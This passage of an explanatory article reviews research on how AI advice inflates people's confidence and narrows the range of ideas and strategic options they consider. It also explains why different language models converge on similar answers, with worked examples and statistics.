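A wider gap may not matter if accuracy has improved enough. Sun and colleagues argue that it matters when people decide how much to invest according to how sure they feel. As a simple example, suppose a company invests an amount x, which brings in x if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Investing costs x²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If p is the true chance of being right, the expected profit is

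px − x²/2

and the best investment is x = p. A manager who believes the chance is q invests q, and earns (q − p)²/2 less than the maximum. With the average figures for the group that saw only the AI's answer, expected profit rises from 0.198 to 0.234, so the advice pays despite the wider gap. With the figures from the film questions without money at stake, it falls from 0.038 to −0.212.

AI access can also improve calibration. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with a control group. Those with access were more confident throughout but also performed better. When they felt 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for the control group, so both groups were still far too confident.

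### Where the extra confidence comes from

One proposed cause is that people mistake fluency for knowledge, because AI answers often lack the hesitation that shows a person is unsure. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that after seeing a smoothly worded answer, people feel ready to reply with less knowledge of their own. They also cite earlier evidence that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things, because they confuse what they can look up with what they know. A search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

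People may also mistake detail for evidence. One recorded answer in the film experiments was that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, which suits her practical character. She actually drives a Toyota Aygo. The model year makes the answer sound researched, but an extra detail can only make the statement less likely to be true. If there were a 20% chance that Monica drove a Fiat, and one Fiat in ten dated from 2007, the chance that she drove a 2007 Fiat would be 2%.

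On hard questions, people can find a wrong AI answer more convincing than a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI answer without explanations or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% when it was right. Their average confidence rating was also higher after wrong answers (4.92) than after right ones (4.55). The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, and they warn that the pattern probably reflects this choice.

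The AI's apparent certainty can also carry over to the user. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and stayed there when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect. A manager who has spent the morning working with a very confident assistant may therefore feel surer than usual about a decision made without it that afternoon.

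This would do less harm if the AI were more confident when it was right. But in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models' confidence was largely unrelated to whether their answers were correct. It was also higher when the researchers presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented it as the user's. Confidence was more informative in Sun and colleagues' study, where the answers participants saw were right almost 80% of the time when the model's confidence was above 90%, and about half the time when it was lower.

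It is not clear which cause matters most. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people may simply trust the AI, or may find it easier to commit to an answer when one is already on screen. Their experiments cannot separate these possibilities from the effect of fluency. Familiarity with AI does not seem to help. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance across the board, and those with higher AI literacy did so more.

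### Explanations, trust and responsibility

A company might try to correct overconfidence by showing people the reasons behind a recommendation. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested how such explanations affect reliance. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's classification and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's result. The AI was a conventional statistical classifier that was right 98% of the time in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it classified only half of the cars in the experiment correctly. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

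Over the twelve cars, the AI led participants to correct 0.60 wrong answers and abandon 1.00 right ones on average. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. People with either attitude abandoned more right answers. The researchers suggest that people check less carefully when they feel the AI shares responsibility for the result.

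Among people with the same levels of trust and felt responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. In the statistical model, this direct link had a coefficient of −0.255, but the links through trust and responsibility added up to +0.428. The net coefficient was +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent tended to abandon more right answers overall.

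The causal evidence is weaker than this account suggests, because Matschak and colleagues randomised only who saw explanations. The links between transparency, trust and responsibility are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and someone who liked the AI may have rated it highly on everything. Trust, felt responsibility and the number of right answers abandoned each had a correlation of only about 0.10 with seeing an explanation. In a sample of 200, chance could easily produce correlations of that size.

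The experiment also did not measure how confident people were in their own answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured this confidence under four explanation conditions and found no evidence that the condition substantially changed how well confidence matched accuracy. The task made more difference, as participants' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with census data than with data about students.

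### Executives forecasting a share price

Business forecasts are harder to check than film details or car prices, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment from Harvard Business Review in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price after consulting either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made less accurate forecasts than those who consulted peers.

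The difference in optimism is more informative than the difference in accuracy, because it reflects the forecasts of hundreds of people, while accuracy depends on one company's share price. Suppose the price starts at $100, the peer groups forecast $102 on average, and the ChatGPT users forecast $108. The peer groups' average will be closer if the price ends below $105, and the ChatGPT users' average will be closer if it ends above. Adding another thousand executives would not change this, since their forecasts would be compared with the same price. To find out whether ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters, researchers would need forecasts for many companies over many periods.

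Some of the optimism may have come from the model. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to forecast short-term share returns. The forecasts were too optimistic overall and extended past trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that changing the prompt reduced this tendency only modestly. Nvidia's price had risen enormously in the preceding years, so a model that extends trends would probably have forecast further gains. Giving that forecast some weight could then have made an executive too optimistic, even one who considered it carefully.

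Chen and colleagues also found that the models' forecast ranges were too narrow. If a range is meant to contain the result 80% of the time but is too narrow, the result will fall outside it more than one time in five. A finance director who uses such a range to decide how much cash to hold in reserve will tend to hold too little.

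## How AI use narrows the options people consider

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set the question and participants judged one answer to it. A company choosing a strategy also has to come up with the possible answers. AI quickly produces long lists of them, and people who use it often end up with more options than they would have listed alone. But different people's options tend to be more alike when they use AI.

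### Counting options and comparing them

Suppose five managers at the water-filter company each name three countries without AI. Poland and Austria come up more than once, but one manager thinks of Turkey and another of Morocco, and the five lists together contain eleven countries. The managers then ask a chatbot, which suggests Poland, the Netherlands, Austria, France and Spain to all five. Each manager now has two more options than before, but the company as a whole has six fewer.

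In the example, AI increased the number of options each manager listed. It may also have increased the variety within a manager's list, if that manager had started with three neighbouring countries. Only the differences between managers' lists shrank, and no manager could see this from their own list.

Variety across people matters because one person's list can include an option that another's lacks. If five managers work alone and each has an independent 30% chance of listing the best country, the chance that at least one of them lists it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If AI raises each manager's chance to 50% but gives all five the same list, the company's chance of considering the best country falls from 83% to 50%.

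To measure variety, researchers usually have software turn each idea into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two ideas with vectors a and b is then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the ideas are unrelated. Averaging this over all pairs of ideas from one person shows how varied that person's list is, and averaging over pairs from different people shows how varied the group is. Scoring each idea for quality involves no pairs at all. For this reason, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) argues that schools that assess only the quality of AI-assisted essays cannot detect that the essays are becoming more alike.

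Early experiments found that language models can help individuals while reducing the variety of ideas across a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write eight-sentence stories and offered some of them up to five story ideas from an AI. According to *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which they co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the AI ideas made the stories more novel, especially those by less creative writers, but also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though it made the collection less varied. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), 36 people produced 1,271 ideas, using ChatGPT for half of their tasks and a creativity tool without AI for the other half. Different people's ideas were more alike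 when they used ChatGPT.

### Nine toys with the same name

In a 2025 paper, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed five experiments by earlier researchers, who had asked people to complete creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other ideas, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton centre where Meincke worked. The ideas people produced without AI were all unique. Nine of the ChatGPT users, working separately, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

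Meincke and colleagues compared ideas produced with ChatGPT to ideas produced in other ways, and the ChatGPT ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. The comparisons all draw on the same five experiments, so they are not independent, but the pattern also held when the researchers measured similarity differently.

One experiment showed no clear drop in the variety of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, the researchers suggested that the task was too constrained for answers to vary much even without AI. For example, if only three countries allowed imports of the company's filters, five managers would list the same three with or without a chatbot.

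The participants caused some of the similarity themselves by typing similar prompts. A language model builds its reply from the most probable continuations of the prompt, so people who ask similar questions tend to get similar answers. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been replaced. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's. Different companies' models also tend to give similar answers, so switching models may help less than it seems. Participants who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside help did not in itself make people's ideas converge. A web search leaves the user to combine several sources, whereas a chatbot can supply a finished toy with a name.

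### How large the effect is across studies

The toy task is an extreme case. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. AI use made people's creative work more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, where

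d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation

If similarity scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen score from the AI group will be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A manager comparing a few AI-assisted proposals with a few others would probably not notice this difference, but it could matter when thousands of people use similar tools.

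An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated a much larger loss of variety, about 0.86 standard deviations, but that estimate was based on only four studies. The newer estimate draws on more evidence and is a better guide to the typical case. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, did not explain it.

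How much AI use narrows people's ideas depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, and in writing and visual art. De Rooij and Biskjaer think people who need a specific solution probably lean more on the AI's predictable suggestions.

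That seems to conflict with Meincke and colleagues' suggestion that a tightly constrained task hides the effect, but both may be right. AI has little to narrow when a task has three workable answers, and people listing uses for a paperclip are free to follow their own associations. The effect may be greatest between these extremes, when a problem has many good solutions but only a few obvious ones. Many questions managers ask chatbots are like this, including which country to enter.

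Only a few of the 19 studies used data from outside the laboratory. They compared essays and artworks that people published before and after generative AI became common, and showed a small but significant loss of variety. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the cause than randomised experiments, because fashions, publishing platforms and the people who publish may have changed over the same period. Most of the evidence in the meta-analysis concerns text.

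### Fixation on an early suggestion

Psychologists call it fixation when an early example or idea constrains the search that follows. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert chess players a position they could win by a familiar method or by a quicker, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar method reported that they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the one they had already found.

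A list from a chatbot can have a similar effect on a manager. After reading "Poland, the Netherlands, Austria, France and Spain", the founder tries to think of a sixth country and comes up with Belgium, another EU member close to Germany. To think of Turkey, the founder would have to start from a different question, such as who has already asked to sell the filters. Like the chess players, the founder may believe the search was thorough.

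Fixation makes people's ideas alike when everyone starts from the same example. If five managers each become attached to a different first idea, each searches narrowly, but the group still considers a wide range of options. De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest in Dolan's article that generative AI amplifies ordinary fixation because so many people see similar suggestions at the same time.

Fixation might also outlast the use of AI. In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed, participants who had worked with AI then did a new creative task, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had not used AI. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show how long the effect lasts. If it lasts even a day, closing the chatbot before a planning meeting may not restore the variety of ideas that managers would have brought without it.

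Seeing AI ideas does not always reduce variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed participants example ideas before asking for one of their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, though not more creative. The comparison group saw examples written by earlier participants, which can also cause fixation. Participants also had to write their own idea, so they could not simply hand in the AI's first suggestion.

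### The stage at which ideas converge

A company can use AI to generate options, to choose among options people have generated, or both. Salas and Hosanagar compared these uses in an experiment modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. One group worked without AI, a second used it to generate captions, a third wrote captions and used it to select among them, and a fourth used it for both steps. AI increased the number and average quality of the captions, with the largest gains when people used it for both steps, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

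Captions were more alike when people used AI to generate them. When people wrote the captions themselves and AI only helped select them, the results were nearly as varied as those produced without AI, likely because the selection was limited to captions that were already varied.

A related experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn tested different ways of dividing the work of writing a story. Stories were most alike when the AI created them and a person approved them. They were somewhat more varied when the person and the AI worked together throughout. When people came up with the ideas and the AI wrote the draft, the stories were about as varied as those people wrote alone. Independent readers also rated stories higher when people kept control of the ideas.

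Together, these experiments suggest that AI narrows options mainly when it supplies the ideas. But participants in the caption contest and the story experiment were given a fixed task. If a chatbot helps decide what the task is, it can influence people's ideas before they list any.

### When AI frames the problem

How people describe a problem determines which solutions they look for. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson developed a theory of how management teams formulate strategic problems. They argue that a narrow formulation limits the search for solutions, and therefore the value a company can create.

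Suppose the water-filter company's profits are falling and the founder asks a chatbot why. It names expensive freight, discounts to retailers and inefficient advertising. These causes suggest renegotiating freight, reducing discounts or advertising differently. If profits are actually falling because households are switching to filters built into their taps, none of these remedies addresses the problem. The founder's list leaves out quitting the household market or selling to hospitals, because nothing in the chatbot's description suggests either option. This is anchoring in problem formulation, in which an early description of the problem limits later thinking and can rule out whole classes of solutions before anyone lists an option.

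*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students at the business school INSEAD. Help from a large language model increased the number of alternatives the students generated, but those alternatives had less strategic focus when students used the model during problem formulation. The researchers did not observe this drop among students who used the model only to generate and evaluate ideas.

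Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered what appears to be the same trial in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. Students would read a short case about a company with declining profitability, identify the causes, list the company's strategic options and choose the best one. They planned three groups of 112 students: a control group working without AI, a group using it for both causes and options, and a group using it only for options.

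The planned measure closest to strategic focus is the share of options that are strategic rather than operational. Two coders who did not know each student's group would classify each option. For the water-filter company, leaving the household market would count as strategic and renegotiating freight as operational. Kim and colleagues also planned to record whether each option meant continuing the current strategy, expanding or leaving the business.

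If focus is the share of listed options that are strategic, it can fall without anyone losing a strategic option. A student working alone might list four options, three of them strategic (75%). With AI, the same student might list eight, four of them strategic (50%). The drop is clearly harmful only if the number of strategic options also falls, or if the extra operational options distract people from the strategic ones.

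The researchers propose that AI's account of the problem anchored the later search. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately. Observing a drop in one AI group but not in the other is also weaker evidence than finding a direct difference between the two groups. With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a modest drop among those who used AI only for ideas and evaluation.

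Other evidence gives little sign that AI improves how people frame problems. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) compared reframing problems by hand with three ways of doing it with a language model. It found that help from the model did not improve the quality of the 280 problem frames that participants considered their best. Participants who followed a structured procedure with the model took 28 minutes on average, compared with 23 minutes for those working by hand.

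### Whether a changed view of the problem worsens decisions

The INSEAD trial measured which alternatives people considered, but a company mostly cares whether it chooses well. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* comes closer to measuring that. Its 348 participants, who had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, watched videos about two startups, listed the pros and cons of each and predicted which would be more successful. Only some used a language model, and about half had just three minutes to evaluate each startup.

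The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as market size, costs and funding. The table shows how many categories each participant covered, totaled across both startups.

| Average result | No AI, no time limit | AI, no time limit | No AI, time limit | AI, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
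| Share of points beyond customers and marketing | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Chose the more successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

AI widened people's view of the problem here. Those without it wrote mostly about what customers would see, while those with it paid more attention to matters such as costs, competitors and funding. But the AI users covered each category in less detail and reported more information overload.

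AI users' views of the startups were also less similar to the average participant's, which appears to contradict the finding that AI makes people's ideas alike. But some of the difference probably comes from the measure. Most participants had short lists, so AI users' longer lists would differ from the average even if they were all identical. Breadth and similarity to the average were negatively correlated (−0.80). To find out whether AI users thought alike, the researchers would need to compare them with each other.

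The broader view did not produce significantly better predictions. Across both time conditions, about 65% of the people with AI chose the more successful startup, compared with 58% of those without it. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Everyone judged the same pair of startups, so, as with the Nvidia forecasts, a different case might reverse the result. The experiment gives no support to the claim that AI's influence on how people see a problem leads to worse choices, but it does not show that this influence is harmless.

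### When variety is worth more than quality

A company that needs only one acceptable idea can do well with AI even if everyone else gets the same idea. Variety becomes valuable when the company collects many ideas and pursues the best. If the value of ideas follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the best of n independent ideas is

expected best = μ + eₙσ

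where eₙ grows with the number of ideas, from 0 for one idea to 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. Suppose people's own ideas have an average value of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and AI-assisted ideas have an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Ideas collected | Best idea, people alone | Best idea, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 67.3 |

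In this calculation, AI gives the better result when a company collects one or two ideas and the worse result when it collects ten. The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. If the company cannot and chooses at random, it can expect only the average value however many ideas it collects, so AI is the better choice because its average is higher. The calculation also assumes that ideas that differ more in meaning differ more in value, which is plausible but may not be true.

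In *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), Boussioux, Lane and colleagues compared a human crowd with human-guided AI on a realistic business problem. They invited proposals for the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials that would otherwise become waste, and 125 people from various industries took part. The researchers used a language model to produce a competing set. 300 outside evaluators each judged 13 of the 234 proposals, but a high rating did not guarantee that an idea would work in practice.

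The proposals made with AI scored higher on strategic viability, financial and environmental value, and overall quality. The crowd's proposals were more novel, both on average and when comparing only the most novel proposals from each group. One person in the crowd, for example, suggested an interlocking building brick made from foundry dust and waste plastic. The AI proposals were better for a company that wants a sound plan this quarter, but a company looking for ideas its competitors had not considered had more reason to read the crowd's.

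How people prompted the model affected this trade-off. Boussioux and colleagues either generated each AI proposal independently or told the model to tackle a different problem and offer a different solution each time. The second method worked better, bringing novelty close to the crowd's level without losing the advantage in quality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. However, the researchers designed these prompts carefully, while participants in the toy experiment wrote their own and often asked for much the same thing.

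## Why different AI models give similar answers

If a chatbot recommends Poland, the founder of the water-filter company might ask another developer's chatbot for a second opinion. This helps less if the second chatbot was likely to suggest Poland anyway. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 96 categories, and repeated each question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". When the models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

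People's answers vary more than the models' do. In an older survey of US students, only 31% thought of an oak first when listing trees. For 14 categories, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% for the students' top answer. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while the models gave a single word. The students were more uniform on one question, with 66% naming the United States when asked for a country. The models hardly ever gave that answer.

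### How one model comes to favour an answer

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If writers often compare time to a river, the model learns to give "river" a high probability after "time is a". Researchers call a model at this stage a base model.

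However, models do not simply favour the most common word. Their favourite answer was also the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when the models named a vegetable, 92% of their answers were "carrot".

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on sample requests with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Many developers then add preference training. Human raters compare replies, and a separate reward model often learns to predict their ratings. The developers adjust the language model towards replies that score well. A common version aims for

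new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier habits. Suppose the model is equally likely to call time a river or a weaver, and the reward model scores the river one point higher. With β = 0.5, the river becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the weaver, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model.

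Raters may also prefer familiar replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues that identified a bias towards typical text as a root cause of repetitive output. Reward models may make this worse by scoring one reply above another that people like equally. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models matched the ratings less well among replies of similar quality. This may be partly because correlations tend to fall when the range of ratings is narrow. The researchers did not test whether such scores make a language model more repetitive.

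Finally, software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and its settings can favour the likeliest ones further. A temperature below 1 increases the lead of the likeliest words, and a temperature of 0 always picks the top one. A setting called top-p keeps only the likeliest words, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p. In this invented example, the model is completing "time is a":

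| Setting | River | Thief | Weaver | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 83% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These settings are unlikely to be the main cause of repetition. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still found that most models gave the same answers.

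### Which stage of training matters most

Researchers can compare training stages using open models, whose developers publish versions from different points in the process. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand sample replies. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none were about the five topics to be tested. The tuned model still had a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics, including time, so it had probably learned those favourites before the tuning.

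The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's later metaphors, depending on the topic. The model did not learn implausible comparisons, such as "time is a sandwich", from a single example. Teaching it the sandwich metaphor took five to seven copies.

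The base model also produced some answers much more often than others without any tuning. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the text to be completed, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. They conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens tendencies from the first stage of training. They tested only five topics and tuned only one fairly small model.

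Parikh's results are consistent with this. The largest fully documented model in that study, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the most common answer across the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model and 54% of the time after instruction tuning. Later training raised the rate only to 57%. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh directly compared the probabilities the model assigned to the leading candidate answers, the most common answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after instruction tuning.

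Other researchers find a larger role for preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The difference may come partly from the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 trained with the same methods on different data, and found that they lost different amounts of variety.

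### Why rival companies' models agree

One explanation is that companies train their models on much the same public text. Fortier and colleagues found some support for this in base models from three developers. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but Llama most often compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief. Shared text may give models the same few likely answers, even if the most likely one sometimes differs.

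A second explanation is that companies train their models towards the same preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a few families of models dominate widely used open collections of preference data. Reward models trained on those collections are therefore likely to favour the same writing styles. Developers may also train new models on text that older models wrote, on purpose or because the web now contains so much of it. Jiang and colleagues suggest both shared data and AI-written training text as possible causes, but tested neither.

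All of these explanations remain conjecture for the most widely used commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training data or intermediate versions of the models. Experiments on open models show that habits can form early in training and strengthen later. It is reasonable to assume that commercial models develop the same way, but this has not been proven.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

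A study that Jiang and colleagues published in October 2025 covered more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. The researchers selected 100 requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a motto or describing a product, from 26,000 real requests to a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then turned the answers into vectors and calculated the similarity of each pair with the formula from the previous section, which gives at most 1.

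For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. When two different models answered the same request, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers, which were mostly to different requests, scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some models also shared wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

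The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers, which formed two main groups when plotted on a two-dimensional map. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged this description. The researchers collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, along with metaphors about 11 other topics. A two-dimensional map kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the vectors, so answers that looked close together could be far apart. When the researchers grouped the answers using many more dimensions, their three main methods found between 4 and 41 groups per topic, never two. Time was also one of the least varied topics, which made it a favourable example for the original claim.

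Answers with similar vectors may not express the same idea, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what it compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, sculptor in 18.4%, pickpocket in 16.4% and weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. When the researchers applied the same method to 2,150 answers from 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

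Both teams found that the answers were strongly concentrated, but they disagree about whether the answers form two clusters or one dominant idea with many rare ones. This matters to anyone who wants alternatives, because a model that sometimes produces rare ideas without being asked for them may produce more if the user changes the request.

### Counting the effective number of ideas

A simple count of different ideas can mislead, because it gives a metaphor that appears once the same weight as one that appears 600 times. Schaeffer and colleagues instead calculated the effective number of ideas:

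H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

Here pᵢ is idea i's share of the total, and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the ideas are spread. The effective number of ideas equals the simple count if all ideas are equally common, and is lower if one idea is much more common than the rest.

Suppose ten chatbots each recommend a country to the water-filter company. Eight choose Poland, one chooses Austria and one chooses Turkey. Then

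H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

and the effective number is about 1.9. Three countries came up, but by this measure there is slightly less variety than if five chatbots had chosen Poland and five Austria, which would give exactly 2. The example also shows why an effective number near 2 does not imply two main ideas.

The effective number of metaphors across all 750 answers was 6.23. However, 132 of those answers, all from 5 of the 15 models, offered several metaphors to choose from. The calculation counts each of these metaphors separately, so it covers 1,229 metaphors, of which 49% are river. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used river and the effective number was 1.86.

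The lower figure better describes what happens when a person asks for one idea and gets one. The higher figure includes many metaphors that models gave only in lists. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 never appeared in an answer that settled on one. A manager who asks for several options is therefore likely to see ideas that a single recommendation would have left out.

### What counts as similar

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same request usually share a topic, a language and a rough length, so their vectors will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Almost any such pair will look alike when compared with answers to unrelated requests.

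For a fairer baseline, the researchers compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times as many, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

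The threshold is a poor guide to whether any single pair shares an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen pair with the same idea would score higher than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas. The typical result was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. All 50 might come from one model if every model had a distinct style, whereas a random draw of 50 would include about 22 models if they were interchangeable. The models' answers therefore overlapped only partly.

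The larger gap is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a thousand people might have favoured the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. The student survey that Parikh used predates chatbots, so it avoids this problem, but it covers only one-word answers.

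### Changing the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether five rewordings of the prompt would produce more varied answers. One told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose another approach. Another told it to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Each of the five made the answers' vectors more varied in most comparisons.

The evidence about ideas is more modest. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but chance could explain that increase. The share of answers the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

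Models asked for something unusual can also converge on another common answer. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits accounted for 84%.

### The same meaning in different words

If two chatbots recommend Poland in quite different language, the founder may assume that they reached the conclusion separately. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November 2026, measured meaning and wording separately. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 answers from each model to each question. For each of 25 features, they calculated

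N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D is the average difference between two answers. The answers come from random questions and models, from two different models answering the same question, or from one model answering the same question twice. An N of 1 means that changing models makes no more difference than asking the same model again. An N of 0 means that two models' answers to one question differ as much as randomly paired answers.

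| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, from vectors | 0.91 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Overlap in wording, two measures | 0.34 and 0.51 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |

Models therefore tended to express similar content in different words. The sentence-by-sentence measure is probably the better guide to meaning, because it correlated more strongly with people's ratings of how similar the answers were in meaning (0.61, compared with 0.42 for the overall measure, across 90 pairs of answers).

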